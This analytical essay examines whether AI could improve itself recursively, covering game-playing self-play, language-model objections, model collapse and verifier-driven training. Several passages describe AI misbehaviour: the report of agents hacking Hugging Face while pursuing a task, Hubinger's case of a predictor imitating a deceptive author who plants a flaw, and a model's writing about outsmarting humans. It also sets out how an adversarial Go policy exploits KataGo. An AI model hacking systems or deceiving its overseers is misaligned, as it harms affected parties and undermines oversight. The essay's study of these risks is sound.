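Chalmers assumes that design ability rises with intelligence, but AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go and remained entirely unable to design a Go program.

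### Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about the evidence

Two days after DeepMind's announcement, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the result supported his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge and a market of specialized suppliers were supposed to prevent rapid gains by a single project. AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it played better than its predecessor and had a simpler design. Yudkowsky also noted that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond all of them in about two years. He granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and did not redesign itself, but he thought this strengthened his case because it meant that abilities could jump even without self-improvement.

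Hanson replied that the dispute had been about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools. The best evidence would therefore come from systems with broad abilities, and one strong, simple system was little evidence either way.

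Yudkowsky was right about the value of human knowledge in this case, since centuries of it gave human players no lasting advantage over a program that could generate its own. But Go is unusually favorable to such a program, as he partly acknowledged, and AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't show what would happen in fields where experience is slow or expensive to get. Hanson's expectation that ideas leak also held up well. DeepMind's lead in Go was brief, and by 2019 other groups had built strong programs on the same principles, including ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

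### Amateurish play that beats superhuman programs

Self-play also left a weakness that the ratings did not reveal. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

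The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger KataGo did not detect in time. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a real program encounters only the situations that arise in its own games. If a Go program misjudges rings of stones, the copy it plays against does too, and neither exploits the mistake. Game results measured success exactly, but only against a very narrow set of opponents.

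Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developer had added such positions to its training, and KataGo learned to defend against the original adversary. A new adversary with a larger ring still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at a lower search setting, with a trick that involved no ring at all.
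- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move. At 4,096 simulations it won only 4%, so the defense had done some good. But the adversary from the last round won 42% even at 65,536.
- **A different type of neural network.** The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently. It lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary.

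The third experiment made it less likely that KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they say the cause might be deep learning more generally. They suggest training against a wider variety of attacks or opponents. Defending against any one known attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

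### Learning from experience outside games

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend this kind of learning beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has nearly used up the human data that can still improve strong systems. They also argue that human ratings limit what a system can discover, because it gets no credit for a good idea that its raters fail to appreciate. The agents they propose would instead learn over months or years from the measured consequences of their actions. For example, an agent that teaches a language might be rewarded based on its student's exam results, and one that designs materials based on the strength of a new material.

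Formal mathematics already comes close to the conditions of a board game. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step, so most of its training data was its own. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Investors have put a lot of money behind the broader idea. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Google will supply its computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which wants to build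 agents that never stop learning. The funding shows investors' confidence, but it isn't evidence that the method works outside games.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems never moved from simulators with exact rewards to open-ended problems. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in days because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does. A laboratory that ran a thousand experiments a day would need more than 13 years to match AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games. Simulation can help, but Sutton doubts that it can replace real-world experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes his "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator.

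Scoring is just as difficult. *Echo* (2026) notes that when an agent does open-ended work, nothing automatically checks whether it achieved what the user wanted. Its proposed method learns from how users refine the agent's work, so people are again part of the evaluator. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tries to avoid the need for a score by training agents on the results of their own actions. This can teach an agent what its actions do, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are good.

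Silver and Sutton reply that the world offers many signals that can serve as rewards. For a user who wants to get fitter, a learned reward could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, and the user's satisfaction could correct the combination over time. The agent would then learn mostly on its own, guided by a little human feedback. They concede that this can't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. They also expect the need for physical experience to slow self-improvement, since even an AI-designed drug needs trials, which take time.

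## Language models trained to predict human text

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model learns most of what it knows from text that people wrote. Several critics think a system built this way could never set off runaway self-improvement. Some argue that it can only imitate the people who wrote that text, or that its errors accumulate. Others argue that it doesn't understand the physical world, or that a text predictor has no goals.

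### How next-word prediction works

A language model takes in some text and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose the text is "She filled the kettle and made a cup of". A model might give "tea" 80%, "coffee" 15% and "soup" 1%, and spread the remaining 4% over everything else. Training compares this prediction with the word the author actually wrote. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word, so an unexpected word produces a large loss:

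| Next word in the document | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln *p*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tea | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| coffee | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| soup | 0.01 | 4.61 |

An algorithm then adjusts the weights, *θ*, to reduce the average loss over all *T* tokens in the collection:

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, which the model predicts from only the tokens before it. To write text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

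Pretraining has no feedback loop like AlphaGo Zero's, because a better model doesn't cause better documents to appear in its training data. It does without human ratings, but people write all the examples and choose the loss and the learning rule. The model gets better at prediction, with diminishing returns. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the loss with this formula:

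*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. They estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so doubling the number of weights shrinks the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data shrinks the third by about 18%. Each doubling takes more resources than the last and reduces the loss by less. Pretraining alone is therefore ordinary improvement that comes from people adding resources, and the dispute is about what the resulting models can do.

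### Whether imitation stops near the human level

A perfect imitation of human writing would be no better than the original, so one might expect models trained to predict human text to level off near human level.

Yudkowsky replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. For example, a web page might list numbers with their prime factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes after it. For large enough numbers, nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a scientist can copy an experiment's results from an instrument, but a model has to work out how the experiment went to predict them.

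So the loss function doesn't limit models to human-level performance. Training might still fail to exceed that level, and no model has learned to factor huge numbers from lists like this one. A chess experiment gives some direct evidence. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on records of games by players rated no higher than 1,000, a modest amateur level. When the models mostly played the moves they assigned the highest probability, they reached a rating of about 1,500. Players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. But averaging out mistakes doesn't keep producing such gains, and a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 showed no comparable improvement.

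Pure prediction also limits even a very capable model, because the model produces what a person would probably have written, whether or not it could do better. If someone in 2025 had asked a perfect predictor to continue a document headed "Proof of the Riemann hypothesis", it would probably have produced a flawed proof, because people had written many flawed proofs and no correct ones. Developers get around this by adding training aimed at correct answers rather than imitation.

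### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. He spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, and then left to start a company called AMI Labs. In talks since 2023 he has argued that a model which writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. If each step has a probability *e* of error, and no later step can repair it, the probability that all *n* steps are right is

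*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Chance of error per step | Chance that 500 steps all succeed | Steps at which half of attempts have failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 6,931 |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and neither is true of current models. Errors cluster in the hard parts of a task, and a model that has worked out how to solve a problem may get hundreds of routine steps right in a row. Many wordings are also equally good, so most choices of token can't ruin an answer.

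Correction makes an even bigger difference. Suppose each step still fails 1% of the time, but a check catches nine errors in ten and the model redoes those steps. About 0.1% of steps then end in an uncaught error, and the chance of completing 500 steps rises from 0.7% to about 60%. Models can do some of this checking themselves by rereading their reasoning and abandoning an approach that isn't working. A coding agent can also run its program to see whether it crashes.

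LeCun's argument still applies where nothing catches the errors. A model may overlook a mistake for the same reason it made it, much as KataGo's copies shared a blind spot about rings of stones. Some errors also can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. The formula explains well why unchecked work is unreliable, but it doesn't show that language models can't do long tasks.

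### A model of the physical world

LeCun now puts more weight on another objection, that today's systems lack what he calls a world model. In a lecture in April 2026, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that these systems manipulate language but "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". A world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system might take. The system can then compare actions in advance and choose the one with the best predicted result. LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

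LeCun thinks the training method causes the problem. A model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but it can't do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in that frame, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is unpredictable anyway. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores such details. LeCun said that AMI Labs' video models can already flag physically impossible events (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). In an October 2026 study that offers some support for this approach, he and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model had formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*).

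LeCun also estimates that a child's visual cortex receives about 10¹⁴ bytes of data in four years, or nearly two megabytes for every second the child is awake. All the public text on the internet comes to about the same amount. The comparison shows that vision is also a large source of data, but it exaggerates how much a child learns from sight. Each moment of vision looks much like the one before, while a page of text may condense years of someone's work. Children born blind also grow up to be intelligent.

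Researchers have tested in small settings whether language models have any world model. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to fit it, so training on prediction alone had produced a working model of the board.

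Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained a model on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it gave nearly perfect directions. But the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced detours. Both experiments used small models with narrow training data, so neither settles whether the largest models learn accurate world models. Together they suggest that next-token prediction can produce a world model, but that accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate one.

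LeCun told the RAISE conference in July 2026 that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial video. This is too strong for current systems, since many leading models learn from images as well as text. Even if he is right about factories and household robots, recursive self-improvement may not require handling such signals, since AI research happens mostly on computers. An agent doesn't have to predict exactly what a code change will do if it can run the program in a few seconds and undo the change. LeCun's objection is stronger for experiments that are slow, expensive or irreversible.

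### Learning after training

Unlike a person, a language model usually doesn't retain what it learns from a mistake, because its weights stay fixed after release. It can use any text in its context window, including corrections and its own notes, but once that text is gone, the model is the same as before. A very long task can therefore go badly if the notes leave out something important.

An AI with fixed weights could not rewrite its own network as it works, but it could still help to train its successor. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the industry's claims, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to (Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). For current language models, the best answer is the whole line of models, together with the people and machines that produce it. Having to train a new model lengthens the time between generations,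 so the objection about fixed weights concerns the speed of self-improvement.

### A predictor without goals

AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded it for winning at Go. A language model is pretrained only to predict text accurately, and gets no reward for anything that happens in the world. Some people conclude that such a model can't want power or resist shutdown, because it has no aims beyond predicting the next token.

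The best-known account along these lines is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. It describes a model like GPT-3 as a simulator, which produces text according to learned rules, roughly as the laws of physics produce events. The characters in the text are called "simulacra". The model continues whatever the text begins with, such as a villain's speech or a doctor's advice. The villain may have goals in the story, but attributing them to the model would be a mistake, like attributing a person's goals to the laws of physics.

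*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. The model was continuing a conversation in which someone had chosen an object, without having chosen one itself at the start of the game.

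A language model's output can be harmful even if the model has no goals. For example, a convincing simulation of a skilled computer criminal could write working attack code, which could do damage if software ran it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines how people might safely use a powerful predictive model. The idea is to give the model the beginning of a document, or other observations, that make a useful continuation likely. For example, a researcher could supply the title page of an excellent paper on AI alignment, dated ten years in the future, and let the model predict the rest.

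The trouble is that the model also has to predict who wrote the paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a human writing a paper this good is one in a million, and the chance of an advanced AI writing one is one in ten thousand. Given that such a paper exists, the probability that an AI wrote it is

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.000001) ≈ 99%

If the model treats a misaligned AI as the likely author, its most accurate prediction may be a persuasive paper with a deliberate flaw. The model would be predicting a deceptive author without aiming to deceive anyone itself. The risk grows with the quality of the work requested, because a human is less likely to have written it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking for work that capable people could have produced, and including evidence that makes a human author more likely. This would reduce the risk but give up much of the superhuman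 ability that makes such a model attractive.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to keep advanced AI free of goals by design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions, and that doesn't act in the world. It would have two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by averaging over those theories:

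*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a chemical equally well. One implies that releasing it is harmless, and the other implies a 10% chance of disaster. A system that picked one theory might report no risk, while Scientist AI would report 5%. Scientist AI also treats human statements differently from a system trained to imitate them. If many web pages claim that the Earth is flat, it should try to explain why people write this rather than learn to repeat the claim.

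Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as an aid to human scientists and as a guardrail on agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's planned action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by people.

The proposal addresses the motive for escaping control more directly than the speed of improvement. A researcher could ask Scientist AI which change would most improve an AI model, make that change and ask again. If a short program asked the questions and made the changes, the combined system would be an agent, even though Scientist AI only answered questions. Keeping the system non-agentic therefore depends on how people use Scientist AI as well as how they build it. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents that carry out tasks, so a safe predictor wouldn't by itself stop them.

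### Why the leading systems are no longer pure predictors

The simulator account was written about pretrained models, and leading companies now train their models a good deal further. Pretraining raises the probability of text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning raises the expected score of text that the model itself writes:

*J*(*θ*) = average of *R*(*x*, *y*), with *y* drawn from the model's own answers to task *x*

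*R* is the score from the evaluator. A correct proof that no person would have written could have a large loss in pretraining, but here it gets full marks if the evaluator accepts it, while a fluent, typical but wrong proof gets zero. Training on this score removes the main reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, at least on tasks with a reliable evaluator. Pretraining still matters, because reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if the model never produces a good attempt.

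Developers also turn the model into an agent, which can run code, read the error message and try again, sometimes for days. LeCun argued that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), because they only predict text (reported in Fortune, 2025). His argument is about scaling alone. The leading companies now do more than enlarge a pure predictor, so he could be right and the argument still not apply to their systems.

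The objection about goals is also much weaker now. Training that rewards finished tasks favors persistence, and a model can persist whether or not it "really" wants anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," and blamed badly designed test environments. That may be a fair criticism of OpenAI's engineering, but his description still implies that the agents were pursuing a task.

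### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics has provided the clearest test of predictions about what these systems can't do. In May 2026 a language model at OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released hundreds of results at once.

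On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. It tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

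The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it.

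Under LeCun's formula, a proof of this length would be correct about once in 24 million attempts if each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of error and nobody corrected anything. Lean rejects faulty steps, so the author can replace them. The proof refutes the claim that errors must ruin long reasoning, but it also shows how much such reasoning can depend on an excellent evaluator.

The view that language models only recombine what people have already written has also fared badly. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" because, they argued, the models stitch together sequences of words without reference to meaning. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Whether the models understand meaning is still open to debate, but that debate no longer helps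 predict what they will be unable to prove.

Forecasts of the pace were wrong too. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The computer scientist Aaronson came closer. At a dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he told them not to be sure of such things anymore.

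People contributed a great deal to the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose the problem and worked on it with Claude for months. Claude had learned from human mathematics, and the proof uses Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics from a large community. Other results needed less guidance. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* comparison summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

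Mathematicians can't yet explain the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge first wrote that a version in ordinary language would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. AI has outrun human understanding in this one narrow respect, which fits the general sense of "singularity". This involved no loss of control, because people could check the result without understanding it.

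### What remains of the critics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that current AI could not have found it alone, and that the method depends on formal checking, which is "straightforward in math but difficult to achieve elsewhere". He compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but turned out to be of little use for anything else.

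The need for Alpöge's guidance is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since so many of the October results came from single prompts. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. But Marcus makes a good point about checking. Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence of ability in work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

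Yudkowsky accepts much the same premise and draws an alarming conclusion from it. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky thus disagree mostly about how much of AI research resembles formal mathematics. Some of it does, since a computer can measure whether new code trains a model faster, and Anthropic's test of this showed rapid gains. It is much harder to score a decision about which experiment deserves a month of computing time, or to tell whether a model is safe.

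LeCun's forecast concerns a broader ability. At Brown, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path toward human-level intelligence, and that reaching it was "almost certainly much harder than we think". The mathematical results don't refute this, because a system can prove theorems and still be unable to do a plumber's job. But skill at AI research would be enough for Chalmers's second version of the singularity argument, and a system could have that skill long before it matched people at everything else.

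LeCun's objections also apply only to one way of building AI. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build systems with world models, which he says language models lack. If it succeeds, his objections will give no reason to think those systems can't improve themselves.

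## Language models trained on their own output

A language model can write text far faster than people can, so it could supply its own training data. In some experiments, models trained on text by earlier models got worse over the generations. In others, models got much better by learning from their own attempts at mathematics and programming problems.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, started with a small language model from Meta and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. That model wrote a dataset of the same size, the next model trained on it, and so on for nine generations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to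 34, but training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

Repeated sampling is enough to cause this kind of decline. Suppose that one document in a thousand is about a rare subject, and that a model reproduces the frequency of every subject perfectly. If it writes a thousand new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them covers the rare subject, in which case the next model cannot learn that the subject exists. If two of them cover it, the next model writes about it twice as often. Each subject's share drifts at random from one model to the next, and stays at zero once it gets there.

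| Documents on the subject at the start, out of 1,000 | Chance it has vanished after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

Rare content therefore disappears first. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this idealized case only one subject eventually remains. Larger samples slow the process, and Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that forgetting takes a long time in simple cases with many samples. Real models also add errors, which their successors learn as if they were facts.

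### Keeping the original data

The collapse was worst when the researchers threw away the real articles after the first generation. When they kept a random 10% of them, performance declined only slightly.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with small language models and a collection of children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but the error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

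For a simple linear model, the researchers could work out the error after *n* generations, here as a multiple of the error in the first:

replacing the data: *n*

accumulating the data: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², which never exceeds about 1.64

After 100 generations, replacing the old data with each new batch has multiplied the error by 100, while adding each batch to the old data has raised it by less than two-thirds. The *i*th batch makes up 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so random errors in later batches have less influence. Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and the pictures lost details such as glasses.

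Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth round of one experiment and then leveled off, one group of researchers called this collapse and another took it as evidence that collapse can be avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume that developers delete their old data, which developers don't do. They still regard the loss of rare content as a real danger. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. It also constructs artificial cases, without those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast.

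Keeping the original data prevents a decline, but it does not make a model better than that data. Improving on the data requires some way to separate good output from bad.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training an ordinary pretrained model to solve problems, without showing it any human worked solutions during reinforcement learning (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A simple program scored the final answer or the code. The reasoning could take any form, as long as the model marked where it ended and the answer began.

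Training then compared each answer's score, *r*, with the other scores for the same question:

*A* = (*r* − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same score, so the model learns nothing about how to answer that question.

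On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer and did poorly at writing. DeepSeek fixed much of this in the main R1 model with examples of more readable reasoning and further training, but the mathematics score rose only to 79.8%.

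R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked solutions or ratings from humans. People still supplied the questions, correct answers, scoring rules and pretraining text. Guo and colleagues attribute its success to hard questions, a reliable evaluator and enough compute.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the human questions and answers. In their system, one model both sets programming problems and solves them, and the programming language Python acts as the evaluator. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out the missing part:

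- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- **Induction:** write the program from examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

For example, the model might propose a program that reverses a list, with the input 1, 2, 3. Python runs the program and records 3, 2, 1 as the correct output. It also checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same result when run twice. The model then tries to predict the output, and Python checks its answer.

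The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. If *s* is its average success rate on a problem, the reward for proposing that problem is

1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time receives a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves receives nothing. As the model improves, old problems become too easy to score well, so it has to propose harder ones. The process started from one program, which returned its input unchanged.

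| Starting model | Programming score | Mathematics score | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The mathematics scores rose more than the programming scores, although the model had practiced only on programs. The 7-billion-weight coder model beat the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points overall. But "Zero" refers only to the practice problems, since all the starting models had learned from human text and code.

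Learning to set better problems contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model only for solving problems, not for setting them, its overall score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Setting problems is the part of this loop most like a system improving its own ability to improve, so the result is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement.

The researchers also reported an "uh-oh moment". While working on a problem, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers saw several worrying passages like this and concluded that such systems still need oversight. Like a simulated villain's speech, the sentence needn't reflect any plan of the model's own, and this model could do little except write and solve small programs. But Python scored only the final answers, so nothing in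 the training discouraged such reasoning. Because people no longer chose the problems, they also had one fewer chance to notice it.

### What the evaluator adds

In the collapse experiments, the models trained on all of their predecessors' output, good or bad, whereas DeepSeek and Zhao et al. each used an evaluator to separate right answers from wrong ones.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures, with and without an evaluator that rejected bad ones. The digits degenerated without the evaluator, but with it the model ended up drawing sharp digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images. The evaluator had supplied the extra information about what digits look like. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data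 with Verification* (2026) cites research reporting that selected synthetic data can beat the full human-written dataset in some settings.

The evaluator also limits how much a model can improve. Yi and colleagues prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining moves the model's estimate toward the evaluator's. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10 and the evaluator's estimate is 10.5. A model that starts at 13 will improve, but one that starts at 10.1 will eventually get worse.

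The information can be the result of a calculation rather than a new fact about the world. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing by running a program, because the program and its input already determine the output. But a real model often predicts the output wrongly, so it can learn from the correct output that Python calculates. Similarly, the rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero the correct result of each game. By contrast, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a closed loop, in which a model generates both the questions and the answers, can't add information on its own.

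### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

R1-Zero's scores rose enormously, but the model might already have been able to solve many of the problems occasionally. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An invented example with two problems shows how one model can win at a small *k* and lose at a large one:

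| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

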